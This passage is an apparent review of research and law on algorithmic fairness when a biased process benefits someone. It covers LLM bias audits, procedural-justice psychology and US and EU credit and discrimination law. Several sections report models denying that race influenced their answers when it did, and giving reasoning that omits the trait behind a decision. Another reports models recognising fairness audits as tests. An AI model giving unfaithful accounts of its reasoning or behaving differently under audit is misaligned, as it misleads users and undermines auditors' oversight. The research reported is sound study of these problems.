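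After each list, the researchers asked the model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and required a yes or no answer. When users had given only indirect cues, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. In GPT-4o's neighbourhood lists for Black users, the average Black share was 35.6% when the model then answered yes and 15.9% when it answered no, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no cue. Kantharuban and colleagues report that in every model, lists for users who were not White still leaned towards the user's race after the model answered no. The size of this effect varied a lot, and in GPT-4o Mini's university lists for Black users, the share was 11.18% after the model answered no and 11.17% with no cue.

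These are averages, so some of the denials may have been correct. But a model generates its "no" without checking how it produced the list, so users who suspect that a chatbot has sorted them by race cannot find out by asking it.

White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended were 39.2% White on average in both cases. Lists generated without identity cues therefore suited White users best, at least by this measure, and everyone else had to reveal their race to get a list that reflected it. This partly supports the view that ignoring a protected attribute can itself be unfair.

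But racial share is a crude measure of a recommendation's quality. A Black student may care more about the engineering department or the fees. Revealing one's race could also narrow the options. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities.

### Guesses from hobbies and earlier conversations

Kantharuban and colleagues looked only at what the models recommended. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) examined what models infer about a user, using 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models. The user introduced themselves, with or without stating an identity, and then asked for advice in six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Some conversations used neutral topics and others topics stereotypically associated with a group.

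The researchers trained probes to read the user's identity from the models' activations. In conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. But when the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. Their responses to indirect requests revealed more. When a user asked Llama after such a conversation for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", it wrote one featuring Korean street food and K-pop.

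Stating an identity did not always prevent a wrong guess. For example, when non-binary users talked about hobbies associated with men or women, the guess from the probe for Gemma matched the stereotype rather than the identity they had stated.

To take these readings, however, the researchers inserted the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and examined the activations at that point. The readings therefore show what the model would infer if prompted, but it may not have inferred the trait while recommending a restaurant. An inference also does not always affect the output, as Robbani found with survey answers.

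In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether a model's answers vary with the identity of the user. They used 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, along with each person's sex, ethnicity, age and other details. They placed each conversation before a new question and gave both to Llama 3 or Qwen3. The answers to these questions should not depend on who is asking. For example, some questions asked whether a symptom needs a doctor or what starting salary suits a given set of qualifications.

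In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between men and women or between Black and White users. The differences did not all favour the same people:

| Subject | Who got the more favourable answer |
|---|---|
| Starting salary | Women over men (Llama 3); White users over others (both models) |
| Seeing a doctor | Most groups that were not White were more likely to hear that they should go (both) |
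| Legal rights | Women over men (Llama 3); Black over White users (Qwen3) |
| Government benefits | Men over women (both) |

The largest average salary difference was just over $400. Because the conversations are real, the cues are more natural than in the other experiments, but it is harder to tell which cues matter. Some users may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a difference between Black and White users may be due to country rather than race.

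### Hiring and loan decisions that favour women

Experiments on hiring are closer to Ana's case because the model decides about a person instead of advising them. Earlier researchers gave models résumés that differed only in names or pronouns, and found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the difference in how the models treated them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept the instruction but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page.

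Adding details about Meta to the prompt widened the gap between Black and White candidates' interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small, an open model. Across models, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity to test whether it was responsible, but the gaps remained about as large.

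The researchers also tested anonymised résumés that listed membership of a college alumni network. Even without names, open models preferred candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to otherwise identical candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory.

Colleges differ in prestige and in other ways besides race, so this alone does not show that the models had inferred anyone's race. Better evidence comes from changing the models' activations. From a separate set of short prompts, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average activations for Black and for White people, and took the difference between them as a direction u. They did the same for sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

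v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

If the average position along u were 2 for one group and 4 for the other, every candidate would end up at 3. Across the tests, this adjustment cut the gaps to below 2.5 points and usually below 1. It also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions without using any colleges. The models had therefore probably relied on inferred race. The adjustment also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

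Moving everyone to the midpoint differs from making no inference. Suppose Ana's lender did this and the points changed in proportion. The system would treat every applicant as halfway between a man and a woman and give each 10 points. Ana would have exactly 600 and Ben 605, so both would get loans.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave Black and female candidates interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when only the sign of race or sex changed, and its reasoning did not mention either trait in any of these cases.

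Karvonen and Marks had to choose which traits to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice. One language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, a program writes two versions of every application tested, for example one with a woman's name and one with a man's. The model under test writes out its reasoning and makes a decision for each version. If the feature makes no difference, changing it should flip decisions about equally often in each direction. A feature counts as an "unverbalized bias" if a statistical test finds significantly more flips in one direction and the model cites the feature as a justification in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

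They tested seven models on three tasks and found hidden effects of sex in all three:

| Task | Models with a hidden effect of sex | Size of the effect, always favouring women |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points |
| University admissions | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points |

The remaining models are not necessarily neutral. In hiring, sex came up too often in the reasoning of the other two for any effect of it to count as hidden. The reasoning of one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, often included guesses about applicants' backgrounds, such as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" for an applicant called Shanice.

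Arcuschin and colleagues give an example of how the reasoning can leave out a cause of a decision. Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, reasoning that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Ana could receive similar reasons that were true in every detail and never learn that her sex had made the difference.

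About a third of the effects the method detected, across all features, have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended feature, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for that reason. However, the method caught 85% of the biases that the researchers planted by secretly instructing a model to favour certain features.

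The loan results come close to a real version of Ana's case, but they do not identify anyone in her position. Suppose a model judges a woman's and a man's version of each of 2,500 applications. It approves only the woman's version in 130 cases and only the man's in 80. The difference of 50 is 2% of the total, which suggests that being a woman helps on average. But the model decided on each version only once, and some decisions would flip by chance, so nobody could say which of the 130 women got the loan because of her sex.

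### Audits that disagree

Other researchers have found that models favour men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. All twelve listed the same work history, education and skills. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the model estimated a higher average salary for the men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

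Besides sex, the versions differed in their stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior recruiter. Where the researchers detected this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

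This is consistent with the experiments on interviews. A system could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them, so the same woman could gain at one stage and lose at the next. An audit of only one stage would miss either the gain or the loss.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that race and sex had almost no effect on how models judged applicants. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Only the names on the applications signalled race and sex. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the estimated gap in shortlisting was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval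 −0.5 to +0.2). The models tended to favour the candidate listed first, and this effect was about as large as any effect of race or sex, or larger.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually recognised an obvious audit. When four candidates had identical applications and different names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked to say in their own words what such a request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. But they did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings are not evidence of how the models treat race. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied, where the models rarely volunteered that they were being tested.

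One of their own checks shows how easily an audit can mislead. Rewording the instructions seemed to produce a gap between Black and White candidates of about a third of a point on the five-point scale, but the gap arose because the two groups had been attached to different applications. It almost vanished once the researchers compared the same applications.

Newer models may be less affected by identity, but the design of the audit may also explain part of the result. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve basic profiles in each field and turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could. If most of the twelve were clearly strong or clearly weak, a name would rarely change a yes-or-no decision. Karvonen and Marks found their gaps after adding a company's details or telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In lending, Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings were also too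 imprecise to rule out an effect of the size they were looking for. Their results are good evidence against large effects of names in simple prompts, but a lender can't assume that names have no large effect in its own, more complicated prompt.

### Being treated differently and being better off

Most of these researchers measured whether a model treats groups differently, not whether anyone benefits. Someone whom a model is quicker to send to the doctor may get an early diagnosis or waste an afternoon. Kearney and colleagues count a legal answer as favourable if it gives the user a right against an opponent, but someone who relies on a right they don't have may lose the case. Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applicants are invented, so none of them will repay or default. Ana's loan benefits her because it suits her and she can afford it, and an approval rate doesn't measure either.

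The experiments also usually compare a woman's application with a man's. They rarely compare it with one that gives no clue to the applicant's sex, which is the comparison that matters for Ana, because she is better off than if the lender had not inferred her sex. Suppose a model approves 52% of applications from women, 50% from men and 53% when it has no clue to the applicant's sex. It favours women over men, but women would do slightly better if it could not infer their sex.

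Removing the clues does not guarantee a neutral comparison either. Kantharuban and colleagues included requests without any sign of race, and the recommendations resembled those for White users. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to shift their models' activations towards a state with no information about the user, but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group more often when answering indirect questions. If a model assumes Ana is a man when it has no clues about her, the approval rate meant to show how she would fare without the inference is actually the rate for men.

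## Whether people object to an unfair process that favours them

Suppose Ana finds out about the 20 points. She might be angry, or she might be glad to have the loan and think no more about it. Psychologists have studied these reactions for decades, usually by asking people how fair a procedure seemed to them. The answers show whether people feel wronged, which is different from whether they have been wronged.

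### Winners and losers

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that being heard makes a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) also cites evidence that people think an outcome is fairer if they can give their opinion after the decision is final. These findings are hard to explain if people want a hearing only to get the result they prefer.

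However, people seem to care less about procedure when they win. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the perceived fairness of a procedure was more closely related to people's reactions when the outcome was unfair or unfavourable. These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate the pattern:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedure | 6.0 | 5.0 |
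| Unfair procedure | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The unfair procedure lowers the rating by 2 points among people who lose but only half a point among people who win. If Ana and Ben both learned what the lender did, this pattern suggests that Ana would mind less than Ben, not that she wouldn't mind at all.

Her reaction may also depend on what she is judging. Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that the fairness of the outcome matters more to people's satisfaction with the result, while the fairness of the procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution. Ana could be happy with her loan and still think less of the lender.

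Brockner later reported that the pattern had appeared in more than 40 studies, but took a different form in a much smaller number in which people evaluated themselves. This may be because people learn more about themselves from a result they got fairly. Ana may have taken her approval as a sign that she manages money well. Learning about the points would give her less reason to think so, even though she kept the loan.

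### Passing a biased test

An experiment that comes closer to Ana's situation gave people good or bad news from an algorithm they knew to be biased or unbiased. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited 590 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 579. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid work.

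Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. The rates were nearly the same for every group in one version and differed widely in the other, for example 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The workers then submitted their IDs and received a pass or fail result, which the researchers had chosen at random. Finally, they answered six questions about the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale.

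Failing lowered the average rating by 1.03 points, while unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. For a worker who had expected to pass, the researchers' statistical model predicts these ratings:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates | 4.93 | 3.90 |
| Unequal error rates | 4.54 | 3.50 |

The model therefore predicts that people who pass a biased test will think it fairer than people who fail an unbiased one.

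The model assumes that bias has the same effect on everyone, so it cannot show whether people who passed minded the bias less than people who failed. Wang and colleagues do not report a separate estimate for each group. An average drop of 0.40 could mean that both groups lowered their ratings by 0.40, or that people who failed lowered theirs by about 0.80 and people who passed did not lower theirs at all.

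Their results for men and women give an indirect clue. The biased algorithm always made more errors about women, yet men's ratings fell about as much as women's. The estimated difference was 0.10 points, with a margin of error of almost half a point either way. There is no sign that men cared less about a bias that spared them, but a modest difference could have gone undetected.

The experiment also tested a different kind of unfairness from the one in Ana's case. An algorithm can have unequal error rates without using anyone's sex, and the table did not show whether the errors were wrongful passes or wrongful fails. A closer test would involve telling people that the algorithm had guessed their sex and given them extra points for it.

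Wang and colleagues also varied what they told workers about how the algorithm was made and used, such as whether staff reviewed its decisions. None of these facts had a significant effect on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. But some changed how people reacted to bias. For example, unequal error rates lowered ratings by about a point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own staff had. The researchers suggest that people may trust an internal team to have good reasons for the differences.

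Openness worsened the effect of bias by about half a point, perhaps because people expect more of an organisation that publishes how its algorithm works. An organisation that cared only about its ratings could take this as a reason to publish less.

### Finding out what others received

Lee and colleagues studied 71 people in 23 groups, who divided snacks that they could take home. Everyone assigned points to the items they wanted, and an algorithm shared the items out. Participants rated the fairness of the result once after they saw who had received what, again after an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's points, and a third time after they had a chance to change the division, first individually and then as a group.

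These are the average ratings that people gave their own share, out of 7:

| | At first | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who first thought their share fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| People who first thought it less fair | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |

The explanation seems to have made satisfied people less satisfied and dissatisfied people more satisfied. But Lee and colleagues sorted people by their first rating, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the average when researchers ask again, so some of the change would probably have happened without the explanation.

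The interviews are better evidence that people can object to a result that favours them. Some participants who got their first choice thought the division was less fair once they saw that they had done better than others. One man who had done best in his group complained that the algorithm had favoured his choices. A woman who got more items than she expected wondered whether the other person "gave it all to me because I was a woman", but was reassured to learn that the other person had wanted only certain items.

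Most of these complaints concerned distributive justice. The participants were uncomfortable because somebody else had received less. If Ana felt the same way, she would be objecting on Ben's behalf. The woman's worry is more like the complaint that philosophers attribute to Ana. The woman had also received more than the other person, but she was bothered by the possible reason for it.

Only 22% of the groups changed the division when they had the chance, yet people in all the groups thought it fair afterwards. Some had tried other divisions and found nothing better. Others said talking to the group made the result feel fairer. Because this stage always came last and there was no comparison group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of having control from the effect of the conversation.

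The explanation also led some participants to blame themselves. Twelve blamed any unsatisfactory result on the people who had assigned the points, not on the algorithm. Others found it hard to argue for a different division because they seemed to have done well by the numbers. An explanation can therefore reduce complaints without making a decision fairer.

### Explanations, hearings and robot judges

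Researchers often test explanations on people who have received bad news, since they are the most likely to ask for an explanation. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, mention an experiment of this type that compared four styles of explanation for decisions such as refusing a loan. Among 325 people who saw either a single style or no explanation, the style made little difference. Another 65 people, who saw all four styles for the same decision, tended to think the process less fair when the explanation described a similar past customer than when it described what would have changed the decision.

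Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge a fictional loan process. A right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations improved people's ratings of the information they received. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight helped, and some participants thought it could make decisions less consistent or more biased. These results give some support to the idea that Ana's lender should let applicants challenge its guess about their sex, but they do not show how many successful applicants would care.

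*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two larger experiments, with 1,710 and 5,086 Americans. In the first, participants read about John, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a trial or a lighter prison sentence. The second used only the bail case. John always lost, but the versions varied in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or hard to follow.

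| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the algorithm's version of the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants valued this about as much as a hearing before a human. In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning seemed to participants about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both seemed fairer than either.

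Chen and colleagues estimate that beliefs about accuracy explain 29% of the gap between human and algorithm in the bail case, and beliefs about thoroughness another 27%. The belief that a human judge would understand John's point of view explains 12%, and the feeling that he had a voice explains only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about what else might influence people's answers. The experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the gap may be smaller now if people have come to think AI is more accurate.

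In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) removed the effect of winning and losing by asking people to judge procedures for policing, school admissions and refugee placement without telling them how any particular case turned out. Participants gave the highest ratings to officials who used an algorithm's prediction as additional information, and the lowest to an algorithm that decided alone. Such judgements help in choosing a rule in advance because nobody is defending a benefit they have already received, but for the same reason they do not show how Ana would feel about the benefit she received.

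*The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) describes an experiment by Bedemariam and Wessel that included people the decision favoured. In a simulated application for paid online work, either a human or an AI system accepted or rejected 282 participants. Overall, participants rated the human's decisions as fairer. But the experiment varied who made the decision, and a human can also follow an unfair procedure.

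### Feeling wronged and being wronged

People's feelings can be evidence about what an institution should do. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach argue that a democratic government should respond to citizens' views about procedures, and that people are more likely to obey the law if they think officials treat them fairly. Chen and colleagues see the preference for human judges as a reason, though not a decisive one, to keep them. These arguments apply best to courts and public bodies. A private lender needs its customers' trust, but it does not need Ana to accept its authority the way a court needs a defendant to.

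What people say can also help show what they would agree to. If nearly all women in Ana's position said they would accept the 20 points, the lender would have some excuse for assuming that Ana would too, although it could still have asked her. If most said they would refuse, the lender could not claim to be doing what its customers wanted.

Surveys are also relevant to some of the philosophical arguments. Hellman and Scanlon hold that a practice can be wrong because of what it expresses, and people's usual reactions are some evidence of what that is. Slavny and Parr's argument would be much weaker if most people did not think that Helen acts wrongly.

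People can be content with injustice, which is the main reason for caution. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm's random verdict affected ratings more than twice as much as its bias did. The people who passed liked the algorithm more, but that doesn't show it was fairer to them. Organisations can also take advantage of people's wish to be heard. A lender could add a comment box to its form and ignore every comment, and applicants might think its procedure fairer as a result.

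People can also make the opposite mistake and resent a procedure that treats them properly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the algorithm lower than the human judge, even though the descriptions presented both as highly competent. If the algorithm was as accurate and thorough as the human, the participants who doubted this were objecting to a fault it did not have.

Secrecy is a more serious problem with using fairness ratings to judge a lender like Ana's. Participants can react to a bias only after the experimenter tells them about it, but Ana never learns of her lender's guess. If only perceived fairness mattered, the lender could avoid any complaint by keeping the guess secret.

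Researchers can partly solve this problem by asking what people would think if they knew all the facts. Their informed opinion is a better guide to whether Ana has a complaint than her present satisfaction, but people are not always good at predicting their own reactions. Even informed people may overlook a wrong they are used to, or object out of prejudice.

### What would count for or against each view

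A more direct experiment would give every participant a real benefit and vary how the system decided to award it. Some would learn that the system had guessed their sex and given them extra points, and others that it had not considered their sex. The researchers could also vary whether the system asked permission and whether anyone else lost out. Adding a group that did not get the benefit would show whether winners care less about the process than losers do.

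The results could not prove any of the philosophical views, but they could show which one best fits people's judgements:

| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A process can wrong people it benefits | Winners object even when nobody loses out | Winners object only on behalf of someone like Ben |
| Nothing is wrong unless it makes someone worse off | Objections disappear once people are sure that nobody is harmed | Objections remain even then |
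| People are owed reasons and a say | Notice and a right to refuse remove most objections | People object just as much after receiving both |
| Fairness can require using protected attributes | Objections fall when people learn that the points correct an error | People object even to an open and accurate correction |

Defenders of either view could still explain away an awkward result. If participants objected when nobody was harmed, for example, a harm theorist could again attribute their unease to habits formed in harmful cases. Researchers could test this by asking participants whether they believed the inference was harmless. If those most convinced that it was harmless objected as strongly as the others, habit would be a less plausible explanation, though habits can outlast the beliefs that produced them.

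If participants did not object, someone who thinks the lender wronged Ana could reply that people often fail to notice what others owe them. That reply is weaker if the belief that she was wronged rests mainly on intuition about the case rather than on an independent argument, such as one about duties of consideration.

The experiment would need many participants because its main purpose is to test whether one effect is larger than another. Chen and colleagues calculated that they needed about 5,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting whether a hearing mattered more before a human judge than before an algorithm. It would also help to ask participants to explain their reasons in their own words. Szafran and Bach did this with a German panel and sorted 3,697 answers about automated decisions into 23 categories. In an experiment based on Ana's case, researchers could use the written answers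 to separate people who minded the guess itself from people who minded what happened to Ben.

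## Whether the law treats a flawed process as an injury when the outcome is no worse

If Ana sued the lender, a court would ask how it had injured her. American and European courts have heard many complaints about flaws in a process that made no difference to the result. But almost everyone who brought them had lost something, such as a job or a university place, and the argument was over whether they would have lost it anyway. Ana's case is different because she would have been worse off without the process she objects to.

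### A dollar for a missing hearing

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) arose after Chicago school officials suspended two pupils for 20 days without a hearing. A principal thought he had caught one of them, Jarius Piphus, smoking marijuana. The other, Silas Brisco, had refused to take off an earring, which his school banned as a gang symbol and which he called a symbol of black pride. They sued for damages but offered no evidence of the harm the suspensions had done.

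An appeals court held that the suspended pupils were entitled to substantial damages solely because they had no hearing, even if they deserved their suspensions. The Supreme Court disagreed. If the suspensions were justified, each pupil would get nominal damages of at most one dollar. To get more, he would have to prove that the lack of a hearing, rather than the suspension, had caused him distress.

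The Court held that rights exist to protect people's interests and that hearings are meant to prevent mistaken punishments, which is close to Dworkin's view. But it also called the right to due process "absolute", meaning that people have it whether or not they would have won, and it stressed how much respect for the right matters to society. The dollar could therefore recognize a wrong that caused no harm, or it could just be a way to make officials follow the rules.

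The Court also argued against presuming distress on the ground that people may not know a procedure was defective until they consult a lawyer. That would count against Ana, who never learns of the inference. Her case is weaker still because the constitutional right to due process binds public bodies, not private lenders, and protects people from having something taken away.

### Equal footing and its limits

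In discrimination cases, the Supreme Court has sometimes accepted unequal treatment as an injury in itself. *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) concerned a pension rule that favoured women. Congress had provided that if a court struck the rule down, women would lose their advantage, so the man who challenged it would have received no more money by winning. The Court still let him sue, but it upheld the rule.

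*Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993) applied the same idea to competition. The city reserved 10% of its spending on contracts for firms owned by women or minorities. An association of contractors sued without showing that any of its members would have won a reserved contract. The Court held that the association did not need to show this, because the injury was its members' inability to compete on an equal footing.

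*Texas v. Lesage* (1999) limits damages for such an injury. A white applicant sued the University of Texas after it rejected him for a doctoral programme that took race into account. Of the 223 applicants, about 20 got places, and 73 had both better grades and better test scores than he did. The Court held that he could not get damages for the rejection if the university would have rejected him anyway. He could still have sought an order to stop an ongoing practice without showing that he would otherwise get in.

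Congress had already chosen a similar compromise for employment in 1991. Employees who prove that sex was a motivating factor in a decision win their case even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. In that case, they can get a declaration and their legal fees, but no damages.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) falls between these cases. The Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities, and the association that sued did not have to prove that any particular member would otherwise have been admitted. The Court reasoned partly that places are limited, so favoring some applicants disadvantages others. But it also objected that the universities stereotyped applicants by assuming that race indicates how someone thinks. An applicant who benefited from the policy could make that objection too, although no such applicant brought this case.

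Two other decisions would make it harder for Ana to sue. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police department moved a sergeant out of its intelligence division and gave her job to a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost a take-home car and a regular weekday schedule. The Court held that she had to show some harm to the terms of her employment, but the harm did not have to be significant. Justice Kavanaugh thought a transfer because of someone's sex was enough harm by itself.

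In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages in federal court. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts about them had stayed in the agency's files. The lender's guess about Ana also stayed in its files and, unlike those alerts, was correct.

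### Different reasons for the same approval

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits private lenders in the United States from discriminating by sex, race and several other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the main regulation under the Act, known as Regulation B. The Federal Reserve's own version of Regulation B defines discriminating against an applicant as treating them "less favorably than other applicants".

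That definition makes it hard to accept Popoola and Sheppard's claim that a lender commits disparate treatment whenever it approves two similar people by different reasoning. They are right, though, that a lender can break the law without refusing anyone. The CFPB's commentary applies the ban to application procedures and to the criteria for judging creditworthiness. If women had to produce five years of payslips for a loan that men could get on their credit score alone, the lender would be treating women less favourably even if it approved everybody. But a lender can apply different criteria without treating anyone less favourably, and sex may have nothing to do with why its reasons for two approvals differ.

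A separate rule on credit scoring applies regardless of who benefits. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a scoring system to use age, provided it does not count old age against anyone, but prohibits it from using any other protected trait. A lender that put sex into its formula would break this rule even if it approved both applicants. The exception for age means that American law does not treat all reliance on a protected trait as wrong.

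The commentary also covers neutral-looking criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait. Ana's lender could reply that sex is not one of its inputs, but a lender that deliberately guesses applicants' sex to give women 20 points seems to fit this description exactly.

### American credit rules since 2025

The law treats a lender differently if its model learned the proxy by itself. Until July 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. A neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be illegal unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well with a less unequal practice. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB then removed the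 test from the regulation and stated there that the Act does not provide for it.

The CFPB's main argument is that the credit act has no phrase like "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court has relied on to find disparate-impact liability in other laws. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. They also point out that courts setting punitive damages must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that intention comes in degrees. A better reply might be that the credit act also imposes duties that a lender can break by accident, such as the duty to notify people of a refusal.

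The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the new rule in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July. The last written arguments are due in January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. Disparate-impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws.

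For now, a lender faces less legal risk from a proxy that nobody intended. Managers who discover the proxy and keep it for profit might argue that they do not intend to favour women, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that argument. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could estimate applicants' traits to check their own compliance, but it declined to add guidance.

The rule also makes it harder to favour women openly. For-profit lenders with a written plan could once run special credit programmes for groups that would probably not get loans on ordinary terms, but they can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The National Consumer Law Center says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that this practically eliminates for-profit programmes for historically underserved groups. An American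 lender therefore could not make the 20 points lawful just by announcing them on the application form.

### Direct discrimination without intent in Europe

Nachbar writes that virtually every anti-discrimination regime requires an inquiry into purpose. This claim fits American law better than European law. In the EU, direct discrimination does not require intent. It means treating someone less favourably, because of a trait such as sex, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation.

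The British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) shows how little motive can matter. The council let people of pensionable age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr and Mrs James went swimming at 61, only he had to pay. The council had wanted to help people living on pensions, but the House of Lords still found direct discrimination.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth apply this approach to software in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that a biased algorithm can discriminate directly if it uses a criterion inseparable from a protected trait, as pensionable age was, or if the trait influences its decisions much as an unconscious bias would influence a person's. Lawyers often assume that biased algorithms can only discriminate indirectly. The difference matters because a firm can defend indirect discrimination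 as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, but can rarely defend direct discrimination.

The first argument would probably fail against Ana's lender, because shopping times and phone settings are not inseparable from sex. The second is more promising, because the system predicts each applicant's sex and acts on the prediction.

European law does not always require a victim either. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian garage-door firm said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. An equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The EU's Court of Justice held that the statement was direct discrimination in recruitment, and that national courts could order the firm to stop or to pay damages to the equality body. But the Court reasoned that such statements deter people from applying, which a secret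 inference does not do.

*Test-Achats* (2011) is closer to the lender's practice because it concerned accurate statistics about men and women. An EU directive banned sex differences in insurance premiums but let countries allow them where reliable data supported them. The Court struck down this exception because it had no time limit, which conflicted with the directive's aim of equal premiums. Young women in many countries had been paying less than young men for car insurance and lost that advantage, but the Court did not say that the lower premiums had wronged them.

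### European rights to an explanation

Ana would do better under data-protection law, which depends less on who gained or lost. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and its text is not limited to refusals. A company can still automate such a decision if, for example, this is necessary for a contract, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

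The Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held in 2023 that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Ana's lender calculates the score and acts on it, so it could not make SCHUFA's argument.

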